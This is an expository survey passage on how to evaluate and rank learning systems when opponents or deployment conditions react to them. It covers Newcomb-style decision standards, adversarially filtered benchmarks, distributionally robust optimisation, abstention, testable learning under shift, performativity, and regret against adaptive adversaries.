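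The ranking depends on the payoff of 400. If it were below 60, the evidentialist would rank first. Yet the two players differ only in what they do on tails, and the 400 is irrelevant to that choice under either theory. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently use wealth to argue for their theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise argues that their wealth in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate the theory, because that success does not generalise.

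Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case with no demon or predictor. A prisoner's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the toss 90% of the time, with red indicating torture, and his captors erase his memory between rounds. After a red light, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. Paying cannot affect the toss, so prisoners who pay are tortured as often as those who don't. But evidential decision theory recommends paying, because a red light is weaker evidence of torture if the prisoner may have caused it himself. In one version they calculate, paying lowers his estimate of the chance of torture from 90% to about 87%. An evaluator who scored prisoners by the number of tortures per red light would make the same mistake and rank the payers higher.

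### Two standards of comparison

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, sets out the disagreement as a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Both imagine making the same choice many times. Let *K* stand for a possible state of the world outside the agent's control, such as a full box, and let *V*(*AK*) be the payoff from choosing *A* in that state. The average return from choosing *A* in the long run that someone who chooses *B* would face is

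R(A | B) = Σ Pr(K | B) · V(AK), summed over the states K.

With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Newcomb's problem has four such averages.

| Choice | In the long run a one-boxer faces | In the long run a two-boxer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares how each agent does in its own long run. By her standard, *A* is irrational if the alternative, *B*, satisfies *R*(*B* | *B*) > *R*(*A* | *A*). One-boxing earns $900,000 and two-boxing earns $101,000, so she concludes that two-boxing is irrational. Chloe compares how both agents would do in *A*'s long run. By her standard, *A* is irrational if *R*(*B* | *A*) > *R*(*A* | *A*). In the one-boxer's long run, two-boxing would earn $901,000 and one-boxing earns $900,000, so she concludes that one-boxing is irrational. Learning theorists draw a related distinction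 between ordinary regret and policy regret, which also counts how the environment would have responded to the alternative.

A problem for Chloe's standard is a game in which a predictor, who is right 80% of the time, puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the agent not to open. An agent who always opens the black door averages $20, but opening the white door with the money in the same places would average $80. The reverse holds for an agent who always opens the white door, so both choices fail Chloe's standard.

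Erica also points out that this comparison treats the two agents differently. Someone who opens the white door in the black-door agent's long run does well only because the predictor is forecasting the other agent. Erica thinks that if one agent is predictable, both should be.

Chloe eventually revises her standard. She calculates how much each choice loses compared with the alternative in its own long run, *R*(*B* | *A*) − *R*(*A* | *A*), and prefers the choice with the smaller loss. One-boxing loses $1,000 and two-boxing gains $1,000, so two-boxing still wins. Opening either door loses $60, so both are permissible.

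The revised standard also has a drawback, which Gallow illustrates with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expects the agent to take Y, and is otherwise empty. People who take X average $10, which is $10 less than Y would have given them. People who take Y get $20, which is $70 less than X would have given them on average. Chloe recommends X because the shortfall is smaller, even though people who take it end up with half as much money on average. She argues that people show their rationality through the wealth they create rather than the wealth they are given.

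Ahmed treats two choices as the same if the agent has the same information in both, while Schwarz requires everything outside the agent's control to be the same, including the contents of the box. Each standard favours the theory its defender already holds. Schwarz doubts that either side can prove its standard right, and admits he has no neutral argument for his own.

An evaluator with a practical purpose can also consider how the predictor will respond once the agent is in use. If she will respond as she did in the test, the owner will get the agent's own long-run results, so Erica's standard is the right one. If her response was peculiar to the test, a score that includes it will mislead the owner.

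### Benchmarks filtered against one model

Benchmark developers sometimes make a test harder by keeping only the questions that an existing model gets wrong. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. An evaluator could build one test from the questions A got wrong and another from the questions B got wrong.

| Model | Score on A's errors | Score on B's errors |
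|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 0% |

The models are equally accurate on the full set, but each looks much worse on the test built from its own errors. As in the game with two doors, comparing each system with its rival on that system's own test makes both look bad. If B were a close relative of A and shared 180 of its errors, it would score 10% on A's errors, so the filter also penalises a model's close relatives.

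Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models, all now long out of date. They used four standard sets of questions. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

To filter the questions with AFLite, Phang and colleagues partly trained a model on the task and used it to represent each question as a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on these representations, using random parts of the training data, and removed the test questions that most of the classifiers, rather than the model itself, got right. They repeated this until few questions were left to remove. Then they tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

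Stronger filters produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed from one filter to another, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues point out that all the models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters, so a few questions could move a model several places.

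Models did especially badly on tests filtered with themselves, and chance does not explain this. When Phang and colleagues used each pretrained model both to filter a test and to take it, all of them fell several places in the ranking except the weakest, which stayed last. The copies that took the test were trained on the task separately from the copies that filtered it, so the disadvantage came from the pretrained model they shared.

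As the filter got stronger, the people who had labelled the questions also agreed less about the ones that remained. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the official answer needed the support of only three. Some of the remaining questions may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. On two rounds of the ANLI test, written against RoBERTa-Large, most models scored about as well as random guessing, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below that. The writers had looked for questions RoBERTa-Large would get wrong, so its low score is not evidence that it understood less than a random guesser. Only two of the 18 models in the study had been targeted in this way, so Phang and colleagues drew no strong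 conclusion about such tests.

They recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring the test's difficulty with the model used to filter it. They also suggest filtering with several different models. This would spread the disadvantage among those models, but it would cost more and still select disputed questions. A new model unrelated to any of the filters would still have an advantage over all of them. An evaluator should therefore name the filtering models next to the scores and also publish results on the unfiltered questions.

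### A separate test for each system

Another remedy is to build a separate test against each system. This follows Erica's standard, because each system faces the opponent it would attract, and security researchers already expect attackers to adapt to the defence. But if the evaluator keeps only the questions a system fails, every system scores zero on its own test. It is more useful to compare how hard the failures were to find. If one system fails one question in five and another fails one in ten, both score 0% after filtering, but the evaluator had to try twice as many questions to find each of the second system's failures.

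The comparison is then fair only if the evaluator searches equally hard for failures in both systems. Suppose each attempt to break system A has a 1% chance of success and each attempt to break system B has a 2% chance, independently of earlier attempts. With 100 attempts on each, the evaluator has a 63% chance of breaking A and an 87% chance of breaking B. With 100 attempts on A but only 40 on B, the chance of breaking B falls to 55%, which makes B look stronger than A even though it is weaker.

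An equal number of attempts does not guarantee equal effort either. A developer comparing its own model with a competitor's may be able to inspect its own model's internals but only send queries to the competitor's. Its staff may also have spent years learning how their own model fails. An automated attack applies the same procedure to both systems, but its designers may have tuned it on models that resemble one of them. If one system takes ten times as long to answer, testers cannot give both systems the same number of queries and the same number of hours, so they have to choose based on what they think limits real attackers.

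When no single measure of effort is clearly right, the evaluator can report how the failure rate rises with each one. If system A does better at every level of effort, whether measured in queries, hours or money, it matters little how we convert between these measures. If the ranking changes with the level of effort, neither system can be called more robust until someone specifies how much effort an attacker will make. Outside attackers may also share knowledge and tools for a popular system, so testing both systems with equal effort in the laboratory may not reflect the attacks they will face in use.

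Two systems don't need separate tests when nothing they encounter in use will respond to them. Fog, for example, does not adapt to a pedestrian detector, so an evaluator comparing two detectors in fog should collect one set of foggy pictures, without using either detector to choose them, and test both detectors on it.

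## Limiting the distributions a learner must handle

An evaluator who collects foggy pictures still has to decide how thick the fog may be and how often it occurs. When learning theorists prove guarantees, they similarly limit the distributions that inputs may come from, or they let the learner decline to answer when the inputs look too unfamiliar.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation holds only if training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that drug discovery breaks the independence assumption, because chemists choose which compounds to test.

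Such guarantees also need a hypothesis class *F*, which is a set of classifiers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this set a model. A realizable guarantee assumes that some member of *F* makes no errors, and ensures an error rate close to zero. An agnostic guarantee drops this assumption and ensures an error rate close to that of the best member of *F*.

The realizable assumption shrinks the problem class by excluding every distribution that no member of *F* labels perfectly. The agnostic version keeps those distributions but lowers the standard, comparing the learner's error with that of the best member of *F* instead of with zero.

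Suppose *F* contains a million classifiers, one of them perfect, and the learner picks any that fits all of its 10,000 examples. A classifier with error rate ε fits *n* examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one classifier with an error rate of ε or more fits all the examples is therefore at most |*F*| · e^(−εn). This bound equals 5% when ε is ln(20,000,000)/10,000, so with at least 95% probability the learner's error rate is below 0.17%.

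The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation is agnostic, meaning that it limits the learner's error relative to that of the best rule in the class. With the same class and sample, the margin is 2.6 percentage points, so if the best rule is wrong 30% of the time, a learner that is wrong 32.6% of the time meets the guarantee. Sometimes no rule could do much better. For example, if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that guesses sex from height alone will misclassify at least 40% of them.

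A larger *F* may contain a better classifier, but the learner needs more examples to find it. For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|*F*| with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The dimension is 1 for thresholds on a line and infinite for the curves sin(α*x*).

### When the distribution changes

A company might train a spam filter on its current users' email (the source) and install it for a new user (the target). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for every classifier *h* in *F*,

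target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

*D* measures how much source and target inputs differ. Any two classifiers in *F* disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and *D* is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. λ is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in *F* achieves.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. On a target input, *h* can be wrong only if *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most *D* higher on target inputs than on source inputs, and on a source input they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

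If the source error is 4%, *D* is 5% and λ is 3%, the filter's error for the new user is at most 12%. The company can estimate *D* from unlabelled email, but not λ, which depends on what the new user considers spam. If she wants newsletters and everyone else deletes them, there may be no single filter that suits both. A larger class *F* can only raise *D* and lower λ.

Some developers train a network to give source and target inputs similar representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this cannot make the target error small if no single classifier does well on both.

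Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask which assumptions a learner needs if it sees labelled source examples but only unlabelled target inputs. They consider three:

- The source and target inputs are similar, so *D* is small.
- One classifier in *F* does well on both, so λ is small.
- Any given input has the same chance of each label in both. This is called covariate shift.

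The first two are enough, by the bound. But if either is missing, the other two do not guarantee success for any learner.

An example adapted from *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) shows why. Each classifier labels a number 1 if it is below a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The source inputs are 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, all labelled 0. The target inputs are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.00, all labelled 1. *D* is only 2%, because the source and target points alternate. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no input occurs in both sets. But a classifier that labels every source input correctly mislabels every target input, and λ is 100%.

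Developers often try to adapt by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. The survey describes one case where this helps and another where it is disastrous. In both, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie above 0.9. The best threshold classifier for the source labels inputs below 0.7 as 1 and those above as 0, so it labels every target input 0. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so the classifier labels every target input 1. This cuts the error from 100% to zero if the true target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. (The survey prints the target label in the second case as 1, but its error figures require 0.) The learner cannot tell these cases apart because it sees the same data in both.

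A stronger assumption gives a simpler guarantee. In a 2012 talk, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David considers the case where covariate shift holds and every input is at least *C* times as likely in the source as in the target. The target error is then at most the source error divided by *C*. If *C* is one half, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%.

This is useful only if the learner can get its source error close to zero. Suppose instead that it knows a class containing a perfect classifier for the target, but perhaps not for the source. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can then grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even for a very simple class. By the formula in Ben-David's talk, a learner could need hundreds of trillions of examples to reach 90% accuracy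 with 90% confidence on black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels.

### The worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not try to predict the target distribution. Someone specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that might occur, and the learner looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case expected loss:

minimise over f in F: sup E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], over all Q in 𝒬.

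Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) write in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the approach is usually traced to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how many newspapers a seller should stock when she knows only the mean and variance of demand.

Suppose classifier A misclassifies 5% of a majority group and 30% of a minority group, while classifier B misclassifies 10% of each. The minority makes up 10% of the training data, but its share may rise after deployment. If the minority's share is *q*, A's error rate is 5% + 25% × *q*.

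| Largest share the minority may reach | A's worst-case error | B's worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 10% |

A is better if the minority's share is limited to 20% or less, and B is better if the limit is higher, so whoever sets the limit also determines which classifier is judged better.

When any mixture of groups is possible, the worst-case error is the error on the worst group, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise this worst-group error. For the task of telling blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, they formed four groups by hair colour and sex. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

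The first attempt at worst-group training also gave 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no training loss on any group, so worst-group training has almost no loss left to reduce. With a strong penalty that prevented a perfect fit, worst-group training reached 86.7% on the worst group and 93.5% on average. Ordinary training with a strong penalty reached only 37.8% on the worst group.

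### Choosing the size of the set

Critics of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) say that large sets of distributions make learners prepare for situations that will never happen. Kuhn and colleagues note that early sets, which contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, included some that the data make implausible. Many newer sets are balls, which contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. But *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) warns that a ball large enough to cover the relevant shifts may include impossible ones, while a smaller ball may miss relevant ones.

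Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that some of these balls add nothing to ordinary error for ranking classifiers. The balls they consider contain every reweighting of the training distribution within a limit on a measure such as relative entropy. If the loss just counts mistakes, the worst reweighting puts as much weight as possible on the classifier's mistakes. For a given limit, the worst-case error then depends only on the ordinary error, so the classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors are 100%.

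In the example, a relative-entropy ball just large enough to raise A's error from 7.5% to 30% raises B's from 10% to about 35%. This makes A look better than B, although B is much better for the minority. The ball includes distributions made up largely of B's mistakes, whether or not any real change could single out those mistakes. Hu and colleagues propose restricting the set using knowledge of how the data might shift, for example by allowing only the sizes of known groups to change.

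The objection that the worst case is too pessimistic is weaker when the set of distributions is built from groups. A's worst-case error rate of 30% is the rate that members of the minority already face, and it would be A's overall error rate at a clinic that serves only them.

Several researchers choose the radius from data. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) aims for the smallest radius at which the set contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calculates a radius from separate calibration data, which must be independent draws from one distribution. This radius shrinks to zero as the data grow. That is appropriate for sampling error but not for changes over time, because we can't learn how much next year's distribution will differ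 by collecting more data from last year.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make the same criticism of most existing guarantees, which they say protect against overfitting rather than sizeable shifts. In their own bound on the excess loss after a shift, one term falls as the radius grows, because the set gets closer to the target, and another rises because the learner becomes more cautious. The best radius depends on the size of the shift, which someone has to supply. They note that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift is arbitrary and nothing is known about it.

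Li and colleagues also study an alternative called robust satisficing, in which the user sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius. The method then minimises how quickly the loss can rise above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. They find that DRO does better when the user knows how large the shift will be but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the user knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

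Training data cannot determine how large the set of distributions should be, so people who know where the system will be used should decide. A developer can include the limit in the system's declared conditions of use. It should also publish the error for each group, so that a buyer who expects a different mix of groups can recalculate the error for that mix.

### Declining to answer

Another approach allows any test inputs but lets the learner abstain. In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the learner first trains a classifier *h* on *n* labelled examples. An adversary that knows *h*, the training data and the learner's code then replaces as many of *n* ordinary test inputs as it likes. The learner sees the whole batch without labels and decides which inputs to answer.

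Suppose *F* contains a perfect classifier and has VC dimension *d*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then gives wrong answers to at most a share ε\* of the batch, and its rule for abstaining would reject at most a share ε\* of the original test inputs, where

ε\* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

With *d* = 10 and a million examples of each kind, ε\* is about 2%.

The algorithm looks for another classifier in *F* that agrees with *h* on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats this until it finds no more such classifiers. Suppose *h* is a threshold at 0.55 and the training data has no examples between 0.4 and 0.6. If many test inputs fall around 0.5, the algorithm finds that a threshold of 0.45 fits the training data equally well, and abstains on inputs between the two thresholds. The method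 works because the true classifier always agrees with *h* on the training data. If *h* were wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the true classifier would still meet the search criteria.

The learner has to see the batch because an adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it a million times. A rule fixed in advance would either answer every copy wrongly or have to reject that input from everyone. Waiting for a batch is sometimes acceptable, as when a website could check a day's images together, but a car has to decide about a pedestrian immediately.

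The guarantee has other costs:

- The bound shrinks roughly with √(*d*/*n*), whereas the ordinary realizable bound shrinks with *d*/*n*. Halving it takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable.
- Nothing limits abstentions on altered inputs. If the adversary replaces 30% of the batch, the learner may abstain on that 30% as well as up to ε\* of the original inputs.
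- The correct label for each input must stay the same, and some member of *F* must be perfect. If the best classifier has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

The error rate also counts wrong answers as a share of the whole batch, so a learner that answers only 2% of the inputs can get all of those wrong and still meet a 2% guarantee. For each group of users, an evaluator should report the share of inputs answered and the error rate among those answered. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstentions can fall more heavily on some groups than others, and advise against using the method when the problem is unrepresentative training data.

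Methods that can abstain do not guarantee correct answers on slightly altered inputs either, but *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that they may at least abstain on these inputs instead of misclassifying them.

### Testing whether the guarantee still applies

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, make a single decision about the whole target distribution. Their learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and then either rejects or outputs a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

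- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The learner could in principle estimate *D* and reject if it is large, but all known ways of computing *D* take exponential time, even for half-spaces (classifiers with a flat boundary). *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) adds that such bounds give efficient learners no guarantee unless they make strong assumptions about the test distribution. Klivans and colleagues instead compare simple statistics of the training and test inputs, such as means, variances and correlations. If these match closely enough, a polynomial that approximates the labels well on the training distribution will also approximate them well on the test distribution.

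Testable learning needs no assumptions about the test inputs, but the fast algorithms require training inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. Some classes are also much harder to learn testably. For convex regions in *d* dimensions, ordinary learning takes time on the order of 2^√*d*, up to smaller factors, while testable learning takes on the order of 2^*d*. At *d* = 100, ignoring constants, that is about a thousand steps compared with 10³⁰.

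Completeness is a weak guarantee, since the learner may reject any change in the inputs, even a harmless one. A hospital with a new scanner could lose its error guarantee even though the classifier still works perfectly. Acceptance also guarantees less when no classifier in *F* is perfect, because the error bound becomes a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Since λ depends on the target labels, no test of unlabelled inputs can detect that the labels have changed.

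### How methods compare in practice

Many methods aim to generalise to new environments by learning from several old ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a large comparison from the early 2020s in which none significantly beat carefully implemented ordinary training on the standard benchmarks. One popular idea was to keep only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) notes that later work found cases where this fails.

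More recent results depend heavily on the kind of shift. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested methods on the Adult data, with mixes of more and less educated people as uneven as 90 to 10. Its own variant of group DRO was the most accurate and stable throughout. But group DRO is designed for changes in the mix of groups, so this result is weak evidence about other shifts.

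*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) models the differences between environments, whereas invariance discards them. It aims for good average performance in new environments and identifies when modeling the differences is preferable to discarding them. Li and colleagues also found that the better method depended on circumstances, in a problem about stocking a network of warehouses. Robust satisficing cost less than DRO when early orders were cheap and planners greatly underestimated the rise in demand. The advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and reversed once planners overestimated the rise.

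No method in these studies is best under every shift, and *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes designing useful uncertainty sets as an open problem. A single score can hide how a method's performance differs between shifts, so evaluators can check whether a benchmark's overall score is representative of performance across its subdomains, as *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes.

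### When a system changes its own data

All these guarantees assume that the classifier does not affect the target distribution. But predictions can change outcomes. For example, a navigation app that reports a clear road may fill it with cars. Researchers call this effect performativity, and define a classifier's performative risk as its expected loss on the distribution that results from using it. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies a simple version in which each prediction changes the probability of the outcome according to a linear formula.

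Suppose a road has a 60% chance of heavy traffic, but forecasting heavy traffic lowers that chance to 30%, and forecasting a clear road raises it to 80%. Either forecast is then usually wrong (70% of the time for heavy traffic and 80% for a clear road), as in Gallow's game with two doors.

Kirev and colleagues also describe a medical case, in which a gloomy prognosis makes a patient's disease more likely to progress. If the chance of progression is 40% and a gloomy prognosis raises it to 70%, the gloomy prognosis is wrong 30% of the time and the hopeful one 40% of the time. A system trained to minimise performative risk would choose the gloomy one, and the disease would progress in more patients. In such cases the failure criterion has to include harm to the patient as well as prediction errors.

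Kirev and colleagues prove that any class that is learnable in the ordinary setting remains learnable if the learner knows the form and strength of the effect. The learner can estimate each classifier's performative risk from the original data by correcting for the known effect. The guarantee compares the chosen classifier with the best in the class, each judged on the distribution it would produce. If the effect can be arbitrary, learning is impossible. A fixed test set alone cannot measure performative risk, because it records what happened before anyone used the system. The evaluator also needs a model of how people will respond, or data from a trial release.

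## Limiting what the adversary knows and when it moves

An opponent can deliberately make a forecast wrong, as drivers can by accident when they react to a traffic forecast. Her success depends on what she knows about the next forecast when she chooses the outcome. Learning theorists study this as a game of many rounds. They score the learner by its regret, which is how much worse it did than a comparator, usually the best single action in hindsight.

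### Hiding the coin

Suppose a forecaster predicts bits one at a time, and an opponent picks each bit. If the forecaster is deterministic, an opponent who knows its rule can make every forecast wrong, as in Putnam's construction. After 10,000 rounds, the forecaster has made 10,000 mistakes, while the better of always guessing 0 and always guessing 1 would have made at most 5,000, so the forecaster's regret is at least 5,000. More generally, Blum and Mansour prove in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* that with *N* actions and *T* rounds, an opponent can make any deterministic learner lose every round while the best single action loses at most *T*/*N* of them.

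Letting the forecaster abstain for a penalty of *c* per round does not solve the problem. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) shows that a deterministic forecaster's regret over *T* rounds can still be at least *cT*/2. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, that is at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

Randomising does solve it. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, analyses a forecaster that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−η*L*), where *L* is the action's total loss so far. If η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), then

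expected regret ≤ √( (T ln N) / 2 ).

For two constant guesses and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59. η is about 0.024, so a guess that has made 100 fewer mistakes than the other is about ten times as likely to be picked. The opponent may know the formula, the current probabilities and every past forecast. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) requires only that she choose without knowing the outcome of the current random draw. If she can reproduce the forecaster's random numbers, she can again make every forecast wrong.

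The regret of 59 is an average, but with 95% probability the actual regret is at most about 181. No forecaster can guarantee an average much lower than 59. If the bits are fair coin tosses, every forecaster averages 5,000 mistakes, while the better of the two constant guesses averages about 4,960, so the average regret is about 40.

A stronger comparator than the best constant guess can make the problem hopeless again. Blum and Mansour consider one that may switch actions every round. The opponent then penalizes every action except the one the learner is least likely to take, so the regret over *T* rounds with *N* actions is at least *T*(1 − 1/*N*). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 5,000, even if the coin stays hidden from the opponent.

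### Forecasts that pass any weather

Hiding the coin has the same effect on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. An opponent who controls the weather and sees each forecast first can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) credits David Oakes and Philip Dawid with the proof that no deterministic forecaster can always be calibrated, and Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with the proof that a randomised one can.

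If the forecaster randomises, say by tossing a hidden coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast. She can no longer arrange rain on the 49% days and sunshine on the 51% days.

The construction in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook penalises each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. It then keeps internal regret low, which is the amount the forecaster would have gained by replacing one forecast with another every time it used the first. If it rained on half the days when the forecaster said 30%, saying 50% instead would have cut the average penalty on those days from 0.29 to 0.25. A forecaster with almost no internal regret must therefore be close to calibrated.

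*Approachability, Regret and Calibration* notes that people can take this result as good or bad news. It guarantees a kind of accuracy whatever the weather, but it means that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass the same test as an expert. In the textbook's example, rain falls every second day and the forecast is always 50%. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but misses an obvious pattern. An evaluator could expose the failure by checking odd and even days separately. However, a randomised forecaster can also pass a wide range of such checks if it knows before each forecast which ones apply.

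An evaluator can also make the task possible by changing the failure criterion. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a simple proof that a deterministic forecaster can achieve "continuous" calibration, a weaker standard in which a tiny change in a forecast only slightly changes how the test counts it. This blocks the opponent's trick, which relied on the test treating 49.9% and 50% completely differently.

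### Opponents who react

An oblivious adversary, such as the weather in most forecasting problems, fixes the sequence of outcomes in advance. An adaptive adversary, like a rival in a game, can react to the learner's past actions. The bound of 59 applies to both because the forecaster's probabilities depend only on past outcomes, but low regret may not be very useful against an adaptive adversary.

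Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish two kinds of regret. Let *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be the loss in round *t* after the learner has taken actions *x*₁ to *x*ₜ. For a learner that does not randomise, and with a single fixed action *y* as the comparator,

external regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

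External regret compares the learner's result with what it would have achieved by playing *y* against the same opponent moves, while policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had played *y* from the start.

The two can rank strategies in opposite orders. In one example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. The table shows the results over 100 rounds.

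| Player's strategy | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The defector has no external regret because defecting was the best move against what the opponent did in every round. But the opponent defected only because the defector had. Arora and colleagues warn that a learner can achieve low external regret by provoking its opponent until every action does equally badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive.

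No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that works out which action the learner is most likely to take first. If the learner takes that action, the adversary imposes the maximum loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Otherwise it imposes no loss. With two actions, the learner takes the predicted action first at least half the time, so its expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000 or more. Its external regret is zero, because no later action would have changed the loss.

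The problem becomes solvable if the opponent has a limited memory and reacts only to the current action and the previous *m*. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and make it repeat each chosen action for a block of τ rounds, then give it the average loss for the block. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so she behaves as if the learner had always played it. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds, the new one satisfies

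policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks make the second term smaller but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For a standard algorithm with two actions, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers one round, the best block length is about 74. At that length, the bound is about 40,000, compared with about 3,100 for the original algorithm's external regret. The learner can use this method without knowing *m*.

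The distinction between external and policy regret is analogous to Gallow's two standards, although Arora and colleagues do not discuss Newcomb's problem. Chloe holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as external regret does, while Erica lets the predictor respond, as policy regret does. The analogy is closest in a repeated version where the predictor fills box B only if the agent took one box in the previous round. Always taking both boxes then has no external regret, but its policy regret is about $999,000 a round. This version does not settle the philosophers' dispute, because each choice affects the next round's boxes, so a causal decision theorist who cares about later rounds would also take one box.

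### Opponents who cannot aim exactly

Hiding the learner's coin from the opponent is not enough when the comparator is the best of infinitely many classifiers. Suppose the learner has to label numbers between 0 and 1, and the comparator is the best cut-off, with one label below it and the other above. The opponent first presents 0.5 and tosses her own coin to choose its label. That label determines which half the cut-off must lie in, so she presents the middle of that half next, tosses again, and keeps going this way. Every learner is wrong half the time on average, yet some cut-off fits all the labels. After 40 rounds, the remaining interval is less than a trillionth wide.

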